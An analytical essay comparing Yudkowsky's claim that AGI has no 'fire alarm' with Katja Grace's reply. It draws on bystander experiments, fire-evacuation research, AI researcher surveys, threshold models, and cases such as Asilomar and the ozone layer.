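# Katja Grace's "Beyond fire alarms" and Yudkowsky's claim that AGI has no fire alarm

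## What did Yudkowsky mean by "no fire alarm", and what was his evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in 2017. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky argued that no event before AGI will make it socially safe for everyone to act on the dangers of AI, and that people should stop waiting for one. Katja Grace (2021), who leads the research group AI Impacts and surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, replied with the essay "Beyond fire alarms". She agreed with about half of what Yudkowsky had written but rejected his account of how people come to act on a danger.

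### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky started from a well-known experiment in social psychology. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill out a questionnaire in a small room and, after a few minutes, let smoke into the room. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and the rest sat in eight groups of three with no actors.

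Seventy-five percent of people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who were with two passive actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three real subjects (38%).

The 38% makes the effect look milder than the 10% does because a group of three has three chances to produce a reporter. If each member had behaved as people did when alone, about 98% of the groups (1 - 0.25^3) should have contained a reporter, and three or fewer such groups out of eight would occur by chance about once in twenty million tries. Eight groups is a small sample, and the 75% is also an estimate, but even if the true rate for a lone person were 50%, a result this low would occur only about once in 800 tries. Three groups in eight is about what one would expect if each person independently reported about 15% of the time.

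What happens in the room is usually called pluralistic ignorance. Each member of a group hides their doubts and takes the others' calm as a sign that they have none. Yudkowsky had explained the mechanism years before in his post *Bystander Apathy*, quoting the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People who notice the smoke are unsure what it is and look to the others for a clue. Since nobody likes to appear flustered, they only glance and keep a calm face. Each person therefore sees two calm faces and concludes that there is probably nothing to worry about, so all three can stay seated during a fire that each of them suspected.

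The group also lacks common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. All three students can see the smoke, but none of them knows whether the other two think it is smoke or steam, or what they would think of someone who got up and ran.

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm supplies this. He could not remember ever having left a building because of an alarm when there was a fire, and he rated an alarm as weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people leave when they hear an alarm and stay when they see smoke. If they stayed because they feared wasting effort on a false threat, they should hesitate more at an alarm, since it is weaker evidence. Yudkowsky concluded that they stay because they fear looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for uncertainty about the fire. When an alarm rings, everyone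 knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. From here on, "fire alarm" means what it meant to Yudkowsky, an event that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now due and will not look foolish. His inference depends on people obeying real fire alarms, and Grace disputes that they do.

### Why AGI would have no such signal

Yudkowsky was responding to people who thought AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He pointed out that this view commits them to waiting for some later event that will show everyone that the time has come. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that if astronomers saw an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone who really meant to start later would have a schedule of what to do and when, and Yudkowsky knew of nobody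 who had one. He then gave several reasons why such an event would not come.

One piece of evidence was historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's point was that people say "fifty years" when they roughly mean "I don't see how to do this", which feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. He did not claim that inventions predicted to be fifty years away always arrive in two.

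Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, objected that such cases are a biased sample, because forecasts that failed badly make good stories and get retold. Aird also remarked that Fermi's 10% may have been sound, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and that judging Fermi as a forecaster would take a wide and unselected set of his predictions. This objection seems right. The cases still show that a breakthrough can surprise even the people about to make it, but Yudkowsky also wrote that this is "very often" the case, and he would have needed a count to support that.

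His next reason was that the people with the best ideas determine when a technology arrives, while everyone else judges how far off it is by what they know themselves. An average researcher's sense that AGI is hard is therefore poor evidence about the leading project. A machine-learning practitioner whom other commenters called Sarah replied under the essay that new papers surprised her about as often by how little the field could do as by how much. She would not expect that pattern if secret research were far ahead of published research. Her reply is relevant to how near AGI was in 2017, but she did not disagree with him that there was no fire alarm.

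Tools also improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old the whole research community's best work with neural networks would have to be for a single computer science graduate to be able to do it now in a week. The most common answer was five years. But researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is hard with the current tools, because nobody pays them to do the easy things. Their work will feel just as laborious shortly before AGI as it did decades earlier, so a change in that feeling cannot serve as the signal that AGI is near.

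Yudkowsky's bluntest charge was that confident forecasts of AGI, whether near or distant, were not based on any model of progress. He described a conference panel at which famous researchers agreed that AGI was very distant. From the audience, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered answers: a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, results on the schemas jumped, but not to 80%. The silence interested him more than the jump, because people who can rule things out for decades ahead should find it easy to do so for two years.

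He backed the charge with a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Most were asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A subset were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, by the same standard. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 44 years for tasks and 121 years for occupations, by Yudkowsky's figures (the paper has 45 and 122, counted from 2016). Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people who cannot make an estimate will give one anyway, guided by a sense of which answer is socially desirable.

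A commenter called Scott suggested a more mundane explanation. The researchers who got the occupations question had just answered questions about particular jobs. Having placed each harder job later than the one before, they had to place "all jobs" later still. Another commenter confirmed that the survey asked about four named occupations, then one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated, then all occupations. The medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) fit this explanation well. They are simple medians, so they differ from the combined forecasts above.

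| What machines can do | Median years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 |
| Surgeon | 30 |
| AI researcher | 50 |
| An occupation among the last to go | 100 |
| All occupations | 90 |
| All tasks (a separate question, without the run of jobs) | 40 |

The figure for all occupations is slightly below the figure respondents had given just before it, which makes no sense as a forecast. The effect was already public when Yudkowsky wrote. Grace (2017) had reported in *Some survey results!*, in June of that year, that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the answers.

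Nobody has settled the cause. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated both questions in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 50% dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. They wrote that they did not know what caused the gap, but their list of possible causes included the preceding job questions and an instruction, given only with the tasks question, to assume no major disruption to science. They also suggested that people may take "automating an occupation" to include physical work or actual adoption.

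Respondents' answers also shifted with socially neutral changes in wording. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of 30%. Forecasts this sensitive to phrasing probably do not come from a worked-out model, and Scott too thought that the respondents had not reflected for five minutes. But nothing in the survey suggests that they were guarding their reputations, which was the half of Yudkowsky's explanation that connected the survey to fire alarms.

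The last reason was that people can explain away every feat. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned more about chess than about AI, because the methods that worked for chess were no use elsewhere. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the game of Go, as a more serious sign, since its methods looked fairly general. But he could not prove this to someone who thought that Go was just easier than expected. He also listed the conditions under which prominent researchers had indicated they would believe AGI was close: when they could see how to build it with present tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, and when an AI struck them as smart in the ways that still seemed magical. He thought each of these conditions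 would be met only when AGI arrived, if at all.

He never denied that there would be smoke. He denied that any of it would be beyond argument.

### Three claims

The essay runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. No agreed sign will come. Short of a running AGI, no event will produce common knowledge that action is due.
2. Our uncertainty about when AGI will arrive will stay roughly the same until very near the end.
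3. People should therefore act now.

Uncertainty could change even without an agreed sign. Evidence and worry could grow year after year without a day ever coming when everybody knew that everybody was convinced. Grace's own view is close to this.

A reader illustrated constant uncertainty with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up expects to need twenty more rolls, and still expects twenty more after any number of failures, even just before the 1 appears. This unchanging estimate is rational because each roll has a 1/20 chance of success and a failed roll gives no information about the next one. Another reader objected that people can study AI, unlike a die. Yudkowsky expected something like the die because, after each breakthrough, nobody would know how many more AGI required. He was less confident of this claim than of the claim about signs. He wrote "probably", and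 he allowed that the evidence might, very late, become blatant enough for respectable people to talk of AGI being ten years away.

The case for acting now also depends on other premises, above all that the danger is serious and that useful work is already possible. Yudkowsky cited several technical research agendas to support the second. The lack of an alarm adds a reason to distrust plans to act later. If people are hesitating because they lack permission, and it never comes, they will hesitate until it is too late. He added that if the problem did become common knowledge, it would no longer be neglected, and anyone who had waited for that would have little left to contribute.

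Yudkowsky argued that people would not necessarily respond better once the evidence was stronger. He cited what he called the law of continued failure, which says that institutions that fail massively and obviously do not become competent the next time they are prompted to act. His example was a country that protects all its bank accounts with a plaintext nine-digit number. Such a country will not fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to respond well to the theft would never have set up the system. He had seen something similar among donors to his institute in its early days. Those who had planned last year to give "next year" were quite often planning the same thing a year later. This evidence is thin, since it consists of one invented country and one fundraiser's memory. Historical cases would be better evidence of whether institutions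 learn from shocks.

He also offered a test for readers who feel that a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. They are to imagine that everyone on Earth holds the same estimate and agrees that a certain policy is the right response. If acting then feels easy, Yudkowsky argued, their hesitation was never about the date, since the date has not changed. But the thought experiment removes the embarrassment and also adds the considered agreement of several billion people, which a sensible person would count as evidence for the policy. Someone who feels bolder in the imagined world may have been afraid of looking foolish, or may have been unsure what to do.

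## Do fire alarms work this way, for fires or for any other danger?

Grace provisionally accepted Yudkowsky's account of why people stay seated in a smoke-filled room, but rejected his further claim that a fire alarm's main job is to make leaving socially acceptable. She thought groups usually escape dangers, including fires, without any moment that makes leaving acceptable. When comparing her model with his, she added that she might have misread him.

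| Question | Yudkowsky's model, as Grace understood it | Grace's model |
|---|---|---|
| How does being watched affect people? | They generally do not act on a risk if others might judge their fear. | They act less on average, so concern builds more slowly, but it does build. |
| What happens before AGI? | People stay about as uncertain as they are now. | The evidence keeps changing, and so does the discussion of it. |
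| What would a fire alarm do? | It would free people to act, but none will come. | It would speed things up, as would many other unlikely events. |
| When can people act? | Now, while uncertain, or too late. | At any point in a gradual escalation. |
| What should they do? | Distrust their hesitation and act. | Correct for a bias toward calm, and help others to do so. |

On Yudkowsky's model, someone who has looked at the case for worrying about AGI and found it weak still has a reason to act, because their doubt may really be embarrassment and no later sign will resolve it. Grace thought the lack of an alarm gave no such reason. If most people believed the world was flat, she wrote, no event would suddenly free everyone to say otherwise, but that would be a poor reason to believe it was round before the evidence was in.

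### Do people obey fire alarms?

Yudkowsky started from the observation that people leave when they hear a fire alarm, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Grace collected cases in which people heard an alarm and stayed.

In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with the psychologist Dominic Abrams, a smoke alarm rings while the room fills with smoke. The person sitting alone jumps up to investigate, but the people sitting with actors stay put. Abrams told Grace that the participants were real, but his team never wrote the experiment up. The footage leaves out groups without actors, though he recalled testing them too and said people were always slower in company. Grace treated the film as little more than an anecdote, and conceded that a person surrounded by calm actors may sensibly defer to them. The film also lacks a comparison with the same room and actors but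 no alarm. Even if the alarm had raised the share of people who left from one in ten to one in two, a few minutes of footage might look the same.

In another film, people hear a fire alarm but see no smoke. They wait for someone to tell them what to do. Many grow nervous, and quite a few seem to have assumed that somebody would lead them out if it mattered. When a fire warden in a vest tells them to go, they leave quickly. Grace wondered whether the waiting was "some kind of experiment thing", and it may have been, because volunteers in a study have someone in charge of them and so have more reason to wait than people at home would.

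The most serious case is the fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, which killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Everyone else in the eight-floor building got out. According to the film of the rerun, the diners did not want to leave before paying. Ed Galea, an evacuation expert whom Grace quoted, said instead that people who had already paid could see the smoke and hear the alarms, but thought they had time to finish their meals. Grace was unsure how well supported the story about paying was, but she wrote that people seemed to agree widely that the diners had been especially unwilling to leave. According to a slide presentation she found online, the alarm rang for four minutes and the dead lay close to the fire escape, so they presumably did try to leave, and the alarm may have come too late. The fire also started among foam-filled furniture, which burns fast and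 gives off poisonous smoke, so even a short delay could be fatal.

If the diners did linger, they may have been following the usual routine of eating, paying and leaving, rather than worrying about looking afraid. Research on the King's Cross Underground fire in London, cited by Gold, Thomas and colleagues (2024) in *Occupant complacency in workplace fire evacuations*, found that people in an emergency tend to keep to the script for their role and location.

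Grace also quoted ten tweets, nine of them from a single month, about people ignoring alarms in places such as an airport, a hospital and a student residence. One described a meeting with representatives of the town's fire marshal, where the men hesitated to leave. The tweets show that people sometimes ignore alarms, but not how often, because a search for such cases will find some however rare they are. A reader also pointed out that some of these alarms may have been drills.

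Published research on evacuation supports Grace more firmly. Guylène Proulx, who studied evacuation at the National Research Council of Canada, wrote a bulletin for the construction industry called *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000). *Evacuation*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, reported that people in large buildings tend to ignore alarm signals of any type, mainly because so many are false. A columnist for NFPA Journal (2017), the magazine of the American National Fire Protection Association, encountered an airport alarm that rang so often that the porters ignored it unless a radio call confirmed that the emergency was real.

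Many people do not know what the sound of a fire alarm means. Canada's 1995 building code required alarms to use an international standard signal, which the National Research Council of Canada said would probably become the one sound that "unequivocally" means "evacuate". Canadian Consulting Engineer reported that 94% of occupants did not recognise it. A sound that most people cannot interpret will not give them much common knowledge, although this signal was new and the same people may have understood an old-fashioned bell.

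For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, Proulx (1994) filmed drills in four apartment buildings, each with about 100 apartments, after residents had received a memo announcing a drill for the coming week. People started to leave anywhere from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes after the alarm began. Most of those who heard it started after about two and a half minutes. In a workplace survey that Gold and colleagues cite, 76% of respondents could walk their main escape route within two minutes, so people can easily take longer to start leaving than to walk out.

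Proulx's residents did leave, however, when they heard an alarm they had every reason to think was a drill. This partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because the alarm got people to leave when they had almost no evidence of a fire. But the memo, the printed safety procedures and the local fire department's participation also helped a good deal.

The research on false alarms weakens Yudkowsky's argument more than the films do. He reasoned that if people sat in smoke because they feared wasting effort, they should hesitate even more at an alarm. Many people do hesitate at alarms, for roughly that reason. Porters who wait for a radio call because they have heard many false alarms are weighing the evidence, and embarrassment need not be involved. None of these studies compared smoke with an alarm in the same setting, so embarrassment could still matter less during an alarm. But his argument depends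 on people reliably obeying alarms, which they don't do.

### What an alarm might make common knowledge

Alarms do sometimes get people out of buildings, and Grace went through the ways this might happen. If an alarm works by creating common knowledge, what everyone comes to know can hardly be that there is a fire, since there usually isn't one. She considered four other things they might come to know.

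One is the alarm itself. Ringing is harder to miss than smoke, and nobody will mistake it for steam. But even when everyone knows that everyone has heard the alarm, each person still has to decide how seriously to take it, and can still look timid by taking it too seriously.

A fire alarm might work by making it common knowledge that there is a small chance of fire, say 1%. In theory, people could be more willing to leave when everyone openly agrees on 1% than when they privately put the risk at 5% but their friends might think they are running from a risk of 0.01%. Grace objected that in practice people have no idea how often an alarm means fire, so they cannot all settle on a figure. She also doubted that smoke is as private as the theory requires. Companions who have seen it can tell why someone is leaving, and those who haven't seen it have no reason to think the person is afraid.

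An alarm might instead create common knowledge that leaving is not embarrassing. Grace replied that this only restates the puzzle, because something must first have made leaving respectable.

Grace thought the best candidate explanation was common knowledge that leaving is correct. People would then not have to judge how much risk justifies going outside, which is probably the judgement that others would mock. Yet people often file out grumbling that there is no fire. Grace also expected that if an alarm went off at her house, with no smoke, and she stood outside and called the fire brigade, she would feel silly in front of her housemates and few people would join her. She could not see how everyone had come to agree that leaving is correct.

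School drills may solve that last difficulty. A former schoolteacher wrote to Virginia Postrel's Dynamist Blog that teachers might like to confer before taking their classes outside, but that schools drill the response into them and their pupils. Children who practise together learn what the bell means and see everyone else learn it, which is a natural way for common knowledge to form. But Lund, in *School Fire Drills*, a paper about schools in Des Moines, warned that perfunctory drills could make pupils more inclined to treat every alarm as a drill.

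Grace's most general objection was that an alarm can't easily create common knowledge once people know that a room sometimes ignores one, because nobody who hears it can be sure how the others interpret it. This is right about common knowledge in the strict sense, but people seldom need common knowledge to act. To stand up, a person only has to think the others probably won't mind, and an alarm can make that more likely without making it certain. So the objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of Yudkowsky's explanation, and Grace allowed that something like it may be part of how alarms work. In that version, though, an alarm differs from other evidence only in degree.

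### Excuses, orders and plain warnings

Grace put more weight on reasons for leaving that do not reveal fear. An alarm is impersonal evidence, so a person who gets up to look for a fire is not relying only on their own sense of smell. She compared this to hiring a famous consultancy, a choice nobody can blame you for. She thought people worried about AI benefit in the same way when they can point to a striking new system instead of a private hunch.

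An excuse can also work without being evidence of danger. Someone whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first whiff of smoke can go with her as a dutiful child. Free beer outside would also give people an excuse to leave. Grace suggested that the host of a crowded party during the Covid pandemic could put the drinks outdoors, so that nervous guests could go outside to look for them.

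Authority gives people another excuse to leave, and Grace suspected that this explains much of the evacuation in schools and student residences. Students who stay inside would have to argue with the university police or the fire brigade, so even the least frightened have a reason to go. The official who wrote the rule could do so without looking scared, because it was written long before any particular alarm. An order also specifies what to do. Evidence alone might persuade everyone in a room that someone should investigate, but anyone who wanted to run would be as exposed to ridicule as before.

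She briefly mentioned three other reasons people might leave when an alarm sounds. They may go out of politeness, because leaving is the norm. They may have said earlier that they would leave if the alarm went off, and can now keep their word without seeming nervous. Or they may find the noise unbearable. Grace had left an Oxford residence for so many alarms in quick succession that she had stopped worrying about fire, but she still remembered the sound with horror.

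Authority is the best supported of these explanations. The people in the film moved for the warden, and the airport porters moved for the radio call. Gold and colleagues cite one study that recommends trained wardens to reduce delay and another in which adding a recorded announcement to the alarm overcame people's slowness to respond. Fireco's *Are we desensitised to alarms?*, from a company with an interest in the matter, recommends systems that alert staff first, so that a person can check for fire and tell everyone to leave.

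Grace guessed that fire alarms mostly help by warning people who have not noticed a fire because they are asleep or in another part of the building. When she searched for stories of alarms saving lives, she found only stories of this kind. She admitted that people would not be eager to tell a story about sitting foolishly in smoke until the alarm rang. She also recalled data showing that most people who die in fires were awake, but could not find it again. If the main benefit of alarms is to warn people who have not noticed a fire, we can learn little from them about how to get a group to act when it has already seen the smoke.

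Most of these mechanisms can work a little at a time. Evidence that only a few people have seen makes caution slightly less awkward for them, and so does a half-serious remark from a colleague. Five people can discover that they share a worry without the rest of the building knowing. Grace wrote that events normally escalate gradually, with one person asking whether anyone else can smell something, another thinking it might be smoke, and a third getting up to look.

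Orders from an authority fit this gradual picture less well. A warden's order comes at a definite moment, and it works because someone decided beforehand what would trigger it and how people should respond. Grace recognised this, stressing that people build fire alarms and teach each other what they mean, and she suggested that they could build one for AI. She is closer to Yudkowsky here than her slogan that there are no fire alarms implies, since both thought that fire alarms do not arise naturally.

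### Other dangers

Grace then looked for fire alarms in the history of other dangers, and found much caution but hardly any alarms. Concern about climate change has grown without general agreement on which event should have alarmed everyone. Some people point to Californian wildfires, others to Greta Thunberg's speeches. Worry about Covid rose and fell in waves, and people condemned each other for being too cautious or not cautious enough. The bombing of Hiroshima looks more like an alarm, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Grace also admitted that she did not know enough to say what the right response to such an alarm would have been.

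Grace's best example is recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. As she understood it, a few scientists worried about certain experiments, and concern grew despite opposition from colleagues, leading to the Asilomar conference. The history supports her account. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg to object to a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to pause some kinds of work. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on safety rules, although James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now argued against restrictions. All this happened before anyone had fallen ill or any experiment had gone wrong. But the people who had to agree belonged to a small profession, and most of them depended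 on the same few funders.

The ozone layer is a more mixed case than Grace's account suggests. Going by a quick look at Wikipedia, she judged that the nearest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which supported the theory that chemicals called CFCs were destroying ozone. She noted that the report existed only because smaller groups were already worried. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had published the theory in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. These events fit her model, but international limits came only with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The hole was startling and easy to picture, and it probably helped bring about the protocol. It was not an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, though, because governments had begun negotiating before the discovery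 and scientists were still arguing about the hole's cause when the protocol was signed.

Grace chose dangers that she knew something about, and people mostly know about dangers that others have already raised concerns about. Risks that one person worried about and nobody else took up would not have come to mind. Aird's complaint that Yudkowsky's stories of failed forecasts are a biased sample applies here too.

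One reader of the essay agreed that fire alarms are rare but found no comfort in this. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky would probably agree that they seldom occur naturally, because creating common knowledge takes resources that somebody has to provide. In the reader's view, Grace needed to show that people coordinate well before a disaster without common knowledge. The reader thought the evidence for this was remarkably slim, and cited the Covid pandemic, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl meltdown and continuing global warming as counterexamples.

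This is a good objection. Grace's cases cannot show that people usually act in time, or that an alarm would not have made them act sooner, and she did not claim that they do. She wrote that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and in her model social pressure slows it down. But one of her cases, Asilomar, is enough to refute the idea that people never act on a danger until an alarm frees them to.

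The disasters do not show that a missing alarm was to blame, either. On the evening before Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers warned managers on a call that the cold might cause the rocket's seals to fail, and the managers overruled them. Everyone on the call had heard the warning, but the engineers lacked the authority to stop the launch. A binding temperature limit, set months earlier, might have given them that authority. At Chernobyl, designers knew of a flaw in the control rods that the operators did not understand, so the people in the control room had not all seen the evidence of danger.

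Covid is the hardest of these cases for both writers. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, the highest alert its rules then provided, but most Western governments waited until March to order people to stay at home. The official alarm failed to produce prompt action, much as Grace would expect from her reading about fires. But the gradual escalation she relied on was also too slow for a virus whose cases could double within days. The ozone danger grew slowly enough for negotiators to take thirteen years from the first warning to the treaty.

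## Is embarrassment what holds groups back, and what would help?

In Grace's account of gradual escalation, each casual remark about a possible danger lets the speaker test how others will react. Someone shows a little concern, the others adjust, anyone still worried investigates, and this repeats until the group agrees that there is or isn't a problem. People often disguise an early worry as a joke, which protects them but also lets everyone else laugh and move on.

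Grace was once with colleagues in the central square of a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang nearby. They glanced around, remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject. Grace stayed worried, looked it up on her phone without telling them, and messaged a friend who was better placed to find out. She thought the group had begun to escalate their concern, but the worried ones relaxed when others answered jokes with more jokes. A serious answer might have led the group to worry more. She did not think embarrassment alone had kept them from reacting.

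The bang was as public as any fire alarm. In an experiment in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants read about two characters who saw something happen in each other's presence. In 63% of cases, participants judged that the characters could be said to know that the other knew, and so on to any depth, compared with 23% when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. So Grace's colleagues probably had common knowledge of the bang, but they lacked a shared idea of what it meant.

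In her other example, which went more smoothly, her then boyfriend asked her at three one morning whether she could smell smoke. She could, but she had already checked the house and seen people on Twitter mention the same smell, so he went back to bed. The smoke came from a distant wildfire. Both stories show people finding out what others think, but neither group had to escape from anything.

Grace also had to explain why, if fear is shameful, so many people express fears loudly and on little evidence. She suggested that people mostly mind criticism from their own community, and that concerns often become a sign of belonging to one. Once a few people have left the building, those in the parking lot may grow fond of each other and scornful of those still inside. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, actors give an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of some lines, and many subjects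 go along with them. Grace noticed in a film of the experiments that when one actor gave the right answer, the subject did too, and then treated that actor as a comrade. She thought a single ally often makes a big difference.

Some research on bystanders supports Grace's point about sides. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes experiments by Levine and Crowther in which women watched footage of a man attacking a woman. The women said they were more willing to intervene when among other women, and less willing when among men. If Grace is right, the smoke-filled room is a poor model of a public controversy. Someone who writes an essay calling for action on AI may already lead a group that others can comfortably join.

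### When gradual steps stall

Grace doubted that this process was always good enough. A model from sociology, which she did not use, helps explain how it can fail. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) supposed that each person joins a collective act once a certain number of others, the person's threshold, have joined. His main example was a riot, but he also suggested applying the idea to people leaving a boring lecture and to bystanders in an emergency.

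Suppose ten people are in a room that is filling with smoke. One will leave without waiting for anyone, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to someone who will wait for nine. Each departure triggers the next until the room is empty. But if the person who was waiting for one departure waits for two instead, the first person still leaves and the other nine stay.

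| Group | Departures each person waits for | People who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One person waits for 2 instead of 1 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Everyone in the stuck group except the first waits for one fewer | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

Everyone in a group of *N* people leaves the room only if, for every number *L* from 0 to *N* - 1, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. The stuck group fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person in it has a threshold of 1 or less.

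The stuck group is a problem for Grace. Everyone in it would leave if enough others did, yet an observer who went by their behavior would conclude that nine of the ten saw no danger. Worry can therefore be widespread without most people acting on it, so she cannot assume that small steps will eventually add up. The third group is a problem for Yudkowsky, because it escapes without an alarm or common knowledge, though each person is only slightly readier to follow others. In a real room, unlike this one, the smoke thickens, which should make people readier to leave, and they can speak before they get up.

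A group can get stuck even when everyone badly wants to leave. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, pointed out that if every member is waiting for just one other person to move first, nobody moves. One woman in the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment described this position: "I was looking for some sort of reaction from someone else."

Macy and Evtushenko also found that a little unpredictability helps groups start moving. In their simulations, people sometimes acted before reaching their threshold or failed to act after reaching it, and these mistakes were more likely near the threshold. At one noise level, a person who wants to see two out of ten leave, but has seen only one go, has about a 12% chance of leaving anyway at each step. With this unpredictability, small gaps between thresholds mattered much less, and some groups that had nobody willing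 to go first started moving because someone acted before reaching their threshold.

### Are people hiding their fear?

A threshold could equally reflect embarrassment or trust in other people's judgement. Grace used the name "fear shame hypothesis" for the idea that people everywhere suppress caution in public because they expect others to judge them as fearful. She accepted it provisionally while arguing about alarms but had several doubts about it.

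The groups may have been right. In the smoke experiment, people reported the smoke less often in company than alone, but that doesn't show which of them were mistaken. Three people who all find the smoke doubtful have more evidence than one person does, and someone alone has good reason to go and look for more. The smoke was harmless, so perhaps people on their own are too jumpy and company steadies them. Grace also asked her Twitter followers whether social pressure more often pushed them towards or away from caution when they faced a risk. Most said away, but a fair number said towards.

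This defence of the groups is not very convincing for the smoke experiment itself. People who keep their faces calm share little of their evidence, and subjects would have lost almost nothing by reporting the smoke. But the defence is a good reason not to assume that groups underreact to everything.

Her next doubt came from what the subjects said afterwards. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire, not that they had been frightened and embarrassed. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, several thought it was smog meant to simulate a city, and two, from different groups, suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little or no attention to the others. People in groups also took longer to notice the smoke. The median was under five seconds for people alone and twenty seconds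 for the first person in a group to notice.

Grace did not count this heavily against fear shame, since someone who wants to avoid looking scared may well settle on a harmless explanation. The people in the film also did not look relaxed. But what would have helped depends on what the subjects believed. Permission to leave would have been enough if they secretly believed there was a fire, but if the others' calm had really persuaded them that it was steam, they would have needed evidence as well.

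The third doubt came from an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. The experimenter promised not to listen, and all the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing.

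| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who reported before the victim's microphone went dead | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, assuming that listeners act independently. The first and last rows had only 13 students each, and the middle one had 26. All the students who believed they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others had heard.

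The other listeners could not have seen a student overreact, so fear of their judgement cannot easily explain the difference. Darley and Latané thought the students still worried about making fools of themselves, as well as about spoiling the experiment and feeling guilty if they did nothing. Many who stayed put had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. But a sole listener also risked looking foolish to the experimenter, and usually went for help anyway. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. Grace disliked needing two theories for such similar results.

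The difference between the two results may justify two theories. By the end of the seizure, a victim with five listeners was about as likely to get help as a victim with one, although help would have come more slowly. In the smoke experiment, only 38% of groups of three reported the smoke, compared with 75% of people alone. Leaving things to others may be enough to explain the seizure result, while seeing calm faces seems to make groups even less likely to act. The emergencies were different, so this is only suggestive, but Darley and Latané did warn that their seizure study was unlike a fire, where people can see each other.

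Reporting smoke also differs from leaving a room. One report serves everybody, so each person can hope that someone else will make it. But nobody can leave a burning room on another person's behalf, so diffusion of responsibility cannot explain why diners would stay at their tables in a fire. Work on AI safety is more like reporting, because everyone benefits if a few people succeed.

### What later research found

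Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are less likely to help when others are present. Barleben and O'Mahony report that a 1981 review found this in 48 of 56 comparisons, with about 75% of people helping when alone and less than 53% helping in groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest average reduction in helping of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, among people who knew each other, and when the other bystanders were real participants instead of passive actors. The 10% figure from the smoke experiment is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary groups behave, because it came from people sitting with two passive actors.

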